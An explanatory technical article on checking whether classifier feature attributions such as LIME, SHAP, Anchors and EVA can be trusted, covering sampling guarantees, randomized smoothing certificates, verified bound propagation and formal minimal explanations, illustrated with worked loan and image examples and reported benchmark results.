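Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data spread evenly over three nested spheres that lie very close together. The model accepts points on the inner and outer spheres and refuses those on the middle one. They state that if a linear rule explains a point on the outer sphere with a local loss below one sixth, its ball-shaped region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. One step of their proof needs an upper limit on the size of a patch but relies on a lower one. Using an upper limit that they prove elsewhere in the paper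 gives the weaker bound

⅓ · 0.866^(d−2).

This allows at most 0.6 percent of the data for 30 features, one part in 4 million for 100 features, and a fraction smaller than 10⁻¹⁹² for the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph.

Real data needn't look like nested spheres. For photographs, the researchers argue more informally that a SmoothGrad or LIME explanation is so specific to one picture that its linear rule would work for almost no other natural picture. In tables with few columns, regions can be large enough to audit. They give the example of Anchors, which looks for a large box of inputs in which the model's decision stays mostly the same.

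### What the audit leaves out, and what queries would add

Shapley values fall outside this framework because it isn't clear what region or local rule they correspond to. LIME and SmoothGrad fit it only if we interpret their scores as a local rule for some region, since they usually output a list of scores without stating a region. A lender could help by publishing both the region and the rule.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing the audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. If the lender refuses 95 percent of the people in a region, the rule "refuse" has a local loss of only 5 percent there, but an applicant can't learn from it what to change.

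They conclude that a reliable audit needs an independent party with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data, but they don't prove how much access would be enough. The benefit of choosing queries is easy to calculate, though. With the tolerances from the lending example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that an auditor could test 219 randomly chosen explanations, each with 1,954 queries drawn from inside its region. That takes about 428,000 queries in total, whether λ is 1 percent or one in a million.

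To check an attribution by its local loss, a user would have to know the regions and be able to generate realistic applicants within them, because local loss weights applicants by how often they occur. A user who runs LIME or C-LIME on a model she can query can already do this. She can draw fresh samples from the same distribution and check how well the fitted formula predicts the model's outputs on them.

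## What guarantees can random sampling give?

Fresh samples can support a claim about most of a neighbourhood, but they are not enough on their own to support a claim about all of it, because they may have missed the exceptions.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program draws n independent samples near an input, and the network makes the same decision on every one. Let p be the probability that a sample from the same distribution would lead to a different decision.

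1. A single sample misses this share with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. If p is so large that this probability is below 5 percent, we can reject that value of p with 95 percent confidence.
3. The borderline value satisfies n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if none of n random samples changes the network's decision, the probability p that a sample would change it is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 samples, that limit is about 0.3 percent. If p were larger, fewer than one in 20 sets of 1,000 samples would show no change. If exactly one sample changes the decision, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

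A share of 0.3 percent can still contain many adversarial examples, and an attacker needs only one. For an image with 64 segments, 0.3 percent of the possible masks is 5.5 × 10¹⁶ masks. In the flat-boundary case that Sutton and colleagues analysed, fewer than one point in 3 million changes the decision when there are 100 features, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly include none of these points. Ruling out a share that small takes about 9 million samples.

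The share also depends on where the samples fall. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph moves the picture a distance of about 5.5, and practically never less than 5. If the network changed its decision on every picture between distances 1 and 5, 1,000 noisy copies could still show no change.

### Anchors: rules that hold most of the time

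Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had proposed LIME, published a method in 2018 that makes claims of this kind explicit. Anchors looks for a rule that the explained input satisfies, such as "credit score below 650", under which the model's decision almost always stays the same. An earlier version of the work, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defines the precision of a rule as

precision = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule ), with z drawn from a distribution D.

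A rule's coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025) formally states the aim as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The threshold τ is usually 0.95.

A program cannot calculate a rule's precision exactly, so it draws inputs that satisfy the rule and counts how often the decision stays the same. For a single rule chosen in advance, 50 out of 50 would be good evidence of a precision above 94 percent. A perfect result is weaker evidence when the program compares many candidates, because one of them is more likely to get it by chance. If 100 rules each have a true precision of 90 percent and the program tests each on 50 separate samples, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is about 40 percent. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for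 text keeps the words in the rule fixed while it varies the rest of the document, and uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB to direct extra samples to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The software also favours short rules, since they tend to have greater coverage.

The stated precision is always relative to D. Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone with a credit score below 650 unless their income is above 200,000 dollars. If 2 percent of real applicants with such scores earn more than that, the rule "credit score below 650" has a precision of 98 percent. If the program instead fills in incomes from all applicants, 8 percent of whom earn more than that, the precision is 92 percent and the rule fails the test. If it draws incomes uniformly between 0 and 400,000 dollars, the precision is 50 percent.

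*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the distribution of real data, which suits a question about real applicants. For images, Anchors places the fixed segments on top of other photographs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the resulting pictures completely unrealistic, so high precision on them is weak evidence about the photographs the network will process in use.

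For models built from decision trees, exact methods can check a rule against every possible input. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) did this for boosted trees on five data sets. In that paper, an explanation is "optimistic" if some input fits it but gets a different prediction. Anchors rules were optimistic in 3 percent of cases on lending data, 80.5 percent on the "adult" data and more than 99 percent on two other data sets. LIME's explanations were optimistic in 24 to 94 percent of cases.

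These figures show how often a rule that holds for most inputs fails for some. They don't show that the stated precision was wrong, because a rule with 95 percent precision may have exceptions. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tests Anchors more fairly by calculating the precision of its rules. It reports that Anchors, at the default setting of 0.95, did not produce explanations that were both precise and short, and that the rules often included features the tree had not used for that prediction. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), the word "indie" similarly appeared in four rules for a text model that ignores it. An exhaustive search provably avoids this, so the paper suggests that the default search procedure may be the cause.

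### Randomized smoothing: every input, but a different model

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee for every input within a radius, but for a modified model. The smoothed model g adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs the network f on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, summarise the central result, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The decision of g is the same for all inputs within a distance

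R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The guarantee is possible because an average over noise can't change abruptly. If we move the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by r and still overlaps its old position. The winning class's probability falls the most when its boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. In that case it falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half if r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). This limit is the guaranteed radius, so the program only has to estimate a probability at x, which random sampling does well. If all of 1,000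 noisy copies get the same class, the rule of three gives a lower confidence bound of 99.7 percent for p_A, and the radius is about 2.7σ.

The certificate covers g but not the original network f, as the loan example shows. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. f approves the applicant at her present credit score but refuses her if she gains 31 points, where the spike raises her predicted risk to 57.4 percent. With noise of 10 points, f approves about 99.99 percent of the noisy copies of her present record. If we know this probability exactly, the certificate extends to every score within 37 points of hers, including the one at which f refuses her. The certificate is still correct because g approves her there: only about 1.5 percent of the noisy copies around that score land high enough on the spike for f to refuse them. To benefit from the certificate,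 the lender would have to make its decisions with g, which takes many queries per applicant and can make the decisions less accurate.

### Certifying single pixels of an attribution

Since near-identical images can have very different attribution maps, Anani and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the map itself:

1. Compute the attribution map, then set the top K percent of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.
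2. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of σ = 0.15.
3. For each pixel, test whether it gets the same label with a probability above a threshold τ, here 0.75. If it does, certify the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise, leave it undecided.
4. The certified labels hold for every image within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), or 0.10, with a confidence of 99.9 percent.

This radius is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows all 150,528 values of a photograph to change by only 0.00026 each, about a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The noisy copies are much further from the photograph, at a distance of about 58. The certificate also covers only whether a pixel is in the top K percent of the smoothed map, so the order of the pixels within that group can change.

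A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more samples. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, the certified share fell to zero for every method, as we would expect with 100 copies. A pixel whose true probability was exactly 0.95 would get the same label in all 100 copies 0.6 percent of the time, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1 percent. Certifying a single pixel therefore takes at least 135 copies, even if it gets the same label in every one.

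The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on five image networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used only 100 images because of the computation required. RISE, for example, uses 6,000 masks per map, so the 100 maps needed to certify one image take 600,000 queries.

For maps computed at the input layer, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, came second. The other methods that work backwards from the output, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, had almost no certified pixels. Occlusion did much worse than RISE at this layer, which Anani and colleagues take as evidence that random masks work better than a fixed sliding square. Averaging over 6,000 masks probably contributes to the difference. For most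 methods, the certified share fell as the radius grew from 0.10 to 0.22.

A high share can consist mostly of pixels certified as unimportant, particularly when K is small. To test whether the pixels certified as important are in the right place, the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explained the class of one. They measured what share of these pixels lay in the correct photograph, which would be 25 percent by chance. With K at 10 percent, RISE, LRP and occlusion were nearly perfect. The plain gradient also scored well at the input layer, but it had so few certified pixels that its score covers only a very small part of the map.

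### Selected features that keep the prediction

Many users look only at a list of top features and may assume that these are enough to produce the prediction. Even when they are, revealing another feature can change the prediction. In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), a transformer recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, but its answer changed to "axolotl" when one more patch was revealed.

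A selection of features is stable if revealing any further features leaves the prediction unchanged. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to reveal more, about 281 trillion. Incremental stability with radius r is therefore defined to cover only the addition of up to r features.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing, guarantees this for a modified model that hides features at random and averages the outputs. Each feature stays visible with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can only affect the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of all masks, so no class probability can change by more than λ. The gap between the top two classes shrinks by at most 2λ per added feature, and the prediction is therefore safe for up to

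r = (probability of the top class − probability of the runner-up) / (2λ)

added features.

The proof doesn't require features to be hidden independently, so Xue and colleagues build 64 masks, with each feature visible in exactly a fraction λ of them. They define the smoothed model as the average output over these masks, so 64 queries compute it exactly and the certificate has no sampling error.

But the gap can't exceed 1, so r is at most 1/(2λ). A guarantee for even two features requires a λ of ¼ or less, so a typical mask hides at least three quarters of the image. Hiding this much lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet50. The certificates also appear to be conservative, since attacks often had to reveal far more features than the certificate covered before the prediction changed.

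Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, return to the original network and accept a weaker claim. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of at most r features that leave the prediction unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 random additions are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If 29 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, that is enough to conclude with the same confidence that the rate is above 90 percent. Jin and colleagues present this second result as a certificate of "hard" stability, which they define as allowing no exceptions, but their theorem only limits the share of exceptions, as the rule of three does.

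In tests on images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method did better than a random selection. On the language model RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

The stability rate can be high even when revealing just one more feature changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and selected 49, which leaves 147 hidden. Of all the ways to reveal up to ten more patches, about 93 percent reveal exactly ten, and fewer than one in a trillion reveal just one. The stability rate for r = 10 could therefore be almost 100 percent even if revealing any one patch on its own changed the prediction. Testing each of the 147 patches individually would detect this.

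### How far can a small change move the scores?

For methods that hide features, the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of distance, limits how much the scores can change when the input moves. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that the same limit applies to the output with any set of features hidden, whether they are replaced by a fixed baseline or by values drawn from other records. Occlusion scores and Shapley values both come from differences between two such outputs, so moving the input by a distance r can change either by at most 2Lr.

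If the program draws hidden values from their conditional distribution, the limit rises from L to L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the hidden features changes with the visible ones. For independent features, M is zero. For two normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the formula gives an M of about 5. With outputs between −1 and 1, this adds about 10 to the limit.

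Such bounds are useful only if L is known and small. The one-feature spike network from the section on sampled points has an L of 100 and outputs between 0 and 1. Under the bound, moving the input by 0.01 could change a score by up to 2, the full width of the range from −1 to 1.

### Stable and still wrong

A certificate of stability doesn't certify faithfulness, since a map that never changed would pass at any radius.

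Anani and colleagues saw something close to this in their tests. When they computed maps at the last layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients, had the highest certified shares. Both produced nearly constant, grid-like patterns, and in the four-photograph test they located the correct picture no better than chance. A deletion test would not have exposed the problem, because removing the marked pixels still lowered the network's confidence steeply. The researchers suspect that the grid pattern itself disrupted the network.

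Explanations that select features have the same weakness. Xue and colleagues note that selecting every feature is always stable, since there are no features left to reveal. A stable explanation can also mislead when it selects only a few features. Suppose an X-ray network reports disease whenever a watermark is visible and uses nothing else in the image. An explanation that selects the watermark and the left lung is stable, but a doctor could reasonably believe from it that the network had detected something in the lung.

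## Can the whole neighbourhood be checked instead of sampled?

Verification methods calculate bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a neighbourhood, so they can't miss a narrow spike, as querying individual points can. The bounds can be far too wide, however, and the computation needed to tighten them grows quickly with the size of the network.

### Intervals instead of numbers

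Interval bound propagation passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. At each unit it calculates the smallest and largest results that the incoming ranges allow. The one-feature spike network from the section on sampled points,

f(x) = 100 × [ReLU(x − 0.40) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.41) + ReLU(x − 0.42)],

is small enough to do this by hand for all x from 0 to 1:

1. The inputs to the three units range from −0.40 to 0.60, from −0.41 to 0.59 and from −0.42 to 0.58.
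2. The units' outputs therefore range from 0 to 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58.
3. The output is largest if the first and third units are at their maximum and the second is at zero, which gives 100 × (0.60 + 0.58) = 118. In the opposite case it is −100 × 2 × 0.59 = −118.

The true range is 0 to 1. The bounds of −118 and 118 are correct but very loose, because step 3 combines values that never occur together. The first unit reaches 0.60 only at x = 1, while the second is zero only when x is 0.41 or less.

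The largest output in a sample can be below the true maximum but never above it, the opposite of a verified upper bound. If 100 random queries all miss the spike, the estimated maximum is 0.

To tighten the bounds, we can split the range into equal pieces, calculate bounds for each, and keep the lowest and the highest.

| Number of pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −118 | 118 |
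| 2 | −100 | 100 |
| 10 | −20 | 20 |
| 100 | −2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 pieces, a safety engineer could prove that the output never exceeds 1.1. But having many features causes the same difficulty here as it does for sampling. Splitting each of 64 features into only two pieces gives 2⁶⁴ boxes, as many as there are masks.

### Linear bounds and exact answers

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output then lies below the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

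For the spike network, the upper lines of the first and third units are 0.60x and 0.58x, and x − 0.41 is a valid lower line for the second. Therefore

f(x) ≤ 100 × [0.60x − 2(x − 0.41) + 0.58x] = 82 − 82x,

which is never more than 82. A better choice of slope for the lower line reduces this bound to about 48. If x ranges only from 0.5 to 1, all three units are on and their slopes cancel, so the linear bounds give exactly 0. Intervals gave −100 to 100 for the same half.

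CROWN, a widely used method of this type, calculates the lines backwards from the output. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as sound but incomplete. They never certify a false claim, but they can't certify every true one and sometimes have to answer "don't know".

A complete verifier for ReLU networks can split the problem according to which units are on. The spike network needs only four pieces, separated at 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and is linear on each, so checking the end points gives its exact output range, 0 to 1. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

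### EVA: scoring features with verified bounds

Fel and colleagues turn such bounds into attribution scores with a method called EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis). It starts from the adversarial overlap,

AO(B) = max [ f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ) ],

where c is the predicted class and the maximum covers every other class c′ and every perturbation δ in a permitted set B. This is the largest lead that another class can gain. If it is positive, some perturbation changes the decision.

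Calculating this maximum exactly is usually impractical, so EVA uses an upper bound U(B), the highest verified upper bound among the other classes minus the verified lower bound for class c. The score of a group of features u is the drop in this bound when u is held fixed:

EVA(u) = U(B) − U(B_u),

where B_u contains only the perturbations that leave u unchanged. Fel and colleagues divide each image into a grid of 12 by 12 cells, so one explanation takes 145 bounds, one for B and one for each cell.

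If U(B) is negative, no perturbation in B can change the decision. The failure of an adversarial attack like those in Greedy-AS can't prove this. Likewise, if U(B_u) is negative, holding u fixed is enough to preserve the decision.

The score has no such guarantee, because the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true difference. Suppose the other class's lead is s(x₁) + 5·x₂ − 0.5, where s is the spike network. The explained input is (0.5, 0), and both features may take any value from 0 to 1.

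| | Exact value | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lead, nothing fixed | 5.5 | 122.5 |
| Largest lead, feature 1 fixed | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Largest lead, feature 2 fixed | 0.5 | 117.5 |
| **Score of feature 1** | **1** | **118** |
| **Score of feature 2** | **5** | **5** |

Feature 2 matters more, but interval bounds give feature 1 a much higher score because they are loose on the spike. Splitting the range of x₁ into 1,000 pieces changes the scores to 1.1 and 5, which restores the correct order.

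Fel and colleagues also prove that EVA ranks the features changed by the nearest adversarial example ahead of all others. From the last of those features onwards, the ranking is optimal for Robustness-Sr. The proof uses the exact overlap instead of the bound, assumes that there is only one nearest adversarial example, and sets the radius of B to its distance. Even under these conditions, the theorem can leave most of the order undetermined, because the nearest adversarial example may change almost every feature. In the earlier linear example with slopes of 4 and 3, it changes both features, so the theorem doesn't determine which should come first.

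### Do the bounds improve the explanations?

Fel and colleagues tested how much the verified bounds contribute by comparing EVA with a version that replaces each bound with the largest lead among random perturbations. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

| | MNIST, EVA | MNIST, sampled | CIFAR-10, EVA | CIFAR-10, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.101 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
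| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.736 | 0.621 | 0.290 | 0.270 |
| μFidelity (higher is better) | 0.428 | 0.378 | 0.352 | 0.397 |
| Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Time in seconds | 1.29 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 186.6 |

Verified bounds did better on deletion and insertion, but sampling did better on μFidelity for CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Robustness-Sr for both data sets. The last result is surprising because Robustness-Sr is the only one of the four scores based on worst-case changes. Random noise rarely comes close to the worst case, so the sampled version probably estimates the adversarial overlap poorly. Its good results suggest that a good ranking doesn't require an accurate overlap. EVA's clearest advantage is speed, as it was 11 times faster on MNIST and 15 times on CIFAR-10.

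Fel and colleagues also compared several ways of calculating the bounds on MNIST. The average bound on the overlap fell from 4.58 with intervals to 1.55 with a combination of methods, while μFidelity rose from 0.222 to 0.428. They conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations, but a linear method that works forwards through the network reduced the average bound to 2.66 and still scored slightly worse than intervals on all four tests. The average bound also stayed above zero with every method, so for many images the bounds couldn't rule out an adversarial example.

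Such bounds were impractical for the ImageNet network VGG16, so EVA combined them with sampling. It ran randomly perturbed images through the network up to the second-to-last layer, recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 4,096 units there, and propagated these ranges through the rest of the network. If every sample misses a spike in one of those units, that unit's recorded range is too small and the final bound may be too low, so this version loses EVA's guarantee. It scored best on insertion, at 0.289, but only 0.048 on μFidelity, compared with 0.154 for RISE. It took about a minute per image, five times as long as RISE.

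Good scores on such tests don't necessarily mean that an explanation helps people. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods helped users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

### Feature sets that provably fix the decision

Formal explanations return a set of features instead of scores. A set is sufficient if holding its features at their current values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take within the neighbourhood. It is minimal if removing any one of its features would break the guarantee. Researchers also call such sets abductive explanations.

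Suppose the network from the three-feature example, with output f(z) = 2·z₁ + z₂·z₃, answers "yes" whenever the output is at least 1. For the input with all features visible, fixing feature 1 is sufficient because the output can't fall below 2. Fixing features 2 and 3 together is also sufficient because the output is then at least 1. Neither is sufficient alone. Both {1} and {2, 3} are therefore minimal, but only {1} is the smallest possible set.

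Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute a minimal set as follows:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Let one feature vary, together with all those already freed, and ask a verifier whether the decision could change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again and keep the counterexample that the verifier found.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature.

The result depends on the order in which the features are tested. In the example, starting with feature 1 frees it and leaves {2, 3}, while starting with feature 3 leaves {1}. Someone who received only {2, 3} would not learn that feature 1 has the highest Shapley value.

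VeriX first tries to free the pixels that change the network's confidence least when altered one at a time. On MNIST, this gave sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. An incomplete verifier makes the sets larger, because the method has to keep a pixel whenever the verifier can't decide. Using one raised the average to 331 pixels, but the guarantee still held.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version, VeriX+, which orders the pixels by verified bounds instead. VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches and splits a batch in two only if the test fails. These changes made the sets up to 38 percent smaller and cut the time by up to 90 percent.

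If two features can stand in for each other, like the two identical watermarks, each may pass a test alone even though freeing both could change the prediction. FAME, a method proposed by Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids this mistake by adding up worst-case effects. Suppose a linear bound guarantees the predicted class a lead of 10, and three pixels can reduce it by at most 2, 3 and 7. FAME can free the first two together because they reduce the lead by at most 5. Freeing the third as well could reduce it by 12, so that pixel stays fixed for now. FAME then recalculates the bounds with the freed pixels taken into account and checks whether more pixels can be freed.

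### How often do LIME, SHAP and Anchors fail the check?

A verifier can also check features selected by another method, such as LIME or SHAP, by treating the top-ranked features as a set and looking for a counterexample. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, whose tests on boosted trees the previous section described, also reports the share of LIME's explanations that were sufficient and contained no unnecessary features. It was 76 percent on lending data, 31 percent on the "adult" data and 0.1 percent on German credit data.

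Some counterexamples describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excludes counterexamples that contradict rules found in the data. With these excluded, SHAP did best, with more than 80 percent of its explanations correct in most cases, compared with more than 60 percent for Anchors and 40 percent for LIME. Most of the correct explanations still included unnecessary features.

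For neural networks on images, Bassan and colleagues found that Anchors' explanations were sufficient in at most 25 percent of cases on MNIST, 3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 17 percent on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. As with the boosted trees, this doesn't mean the stated precision was wrong.

A test by Wu, Wu and Barrett shows how much a rule that holds for most inputs can differ from one that holds for all. They kept the pixels that Anchors had selected and replaced the rest with parts of other pictures, 1,000 times per image. The decision never changed for 37 of 100 explanations on MNIST and 15 of 100 on GTSRB. This is a demanding test, since a rule with a precision of exactly 95 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing even 100 independent replacements. The explanations that passed all 1,000 were probably much more precise than Anchors requires.

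The features that Anchors and SHAP select can also agree well with formal explanations. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) lists all minimal sets for linear classifiers and finds the features that appear in them most often. Anchors and SHAP usually selected many of these features, but in some cases they selected none. For these simple models, the exact method was also much faster than both. Anchors took 1.6 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 100 seconds.

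### How large can the network be?

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published an early method for neural networks in 2019. Wu, Wu and Barrett report that it handled networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that told two handwritten digits apart. Methods have improved considerably since then, but the networks they handle are still small. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four such networks. The table gives the average number of pixels in each set and the time per image.

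| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

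FAME on its own was faster in all four cases and gave smaller sets in three. Because its bounds are loose, a set that is minimal under them may not be truly minimal, so the last column adds an exact check.

The first network has 20 hidden units and about 8,000 parameters. The last has about 1,100 hidden units and recognises ten kinds of traffic sign with 90 percent accuracy. VGG16, by comparison, has about 138 million parameters.

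Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a compact residual network for CIFAR-10 and the largest network in the 2025 and 2026 work described here. They believe the resulting explanations are the first formal ones for a network this complex. ResNet-2B's training included adversarial examples, which make a network less sensitive to small changes, so an ordinary network of the same size could be harder to verify. The researchers add that the gap between the bounds and the true outputs widens as networks get deeper.

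Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging units that behave similarly. They add error bounds so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check on the smaller network is inconclusive about whether a feature is needed, they restore some of the merged units and try again. This cut the average time on GTSRB from 6.5 to 2.8 hours, while Anchors took 0.14 seconds.

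Another option is to choose a model that is easier to verify. In an additive model with two classes, we can bound how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead, then free the least harmful features first. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that the number of verification queries then grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and each query involves a small network with one input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models with limited interactions, but proves that finding the smallest set is still extremely hard in general. Both papers state that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

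### Are the guaranteed sets informative?

A guarantee against every perturbation can require fixing so many features that the set explains little. VeriX's sets covered 23 percent of the pixels on MNIST and 35 percent on GTSRB, even though each free pixel could change by only 5 percent of its range on MNIST and 0.5 percent on GTSRB. Wu, Wu and Barrett acknowledge that the permitted change is hard to choose. Almost every pixel has to stay fixed if the change is too large, and the set is empty if it is too small, as happened for a handwritten 0 when pixels could change by 1 percent.

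A large set may still contain useful information. For a handwritten 2, VeriX included black background pixels because making them white could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. A person might not have marked those pixels, but the network's decision depends on them staying black. In VeriX+, the size of the set also helped to detect incorrect predictions and pictures unlike the training data.

A more basic problem is that a worst-case guarantee gives a very rare exception as much weight as a common one. The three-feature spike from the section on sampled points is positive in only 0.0008 percent of the cube of possible inputs. Suppose the decision changes when the spike's output exceeds 0.5, and we explain the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Fixing any one feature at 0.5 guarantees the decision, but fixing none doesn't, because the output exceeds 0.5 somewhere in the cube. The explanation is therefore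 a single feature, and which one depends on the search order.

A refused loan applicant can't learn from a sufficient set what would get her approved. The counterexamples that VeriX saves while computing the set may be more useful to her, since each is a nearby record for which the decision changes. She would still have to check whether she could change her own record to match one, because the verifier can return any record in the neighbourhood, including one in which she is five years younger.
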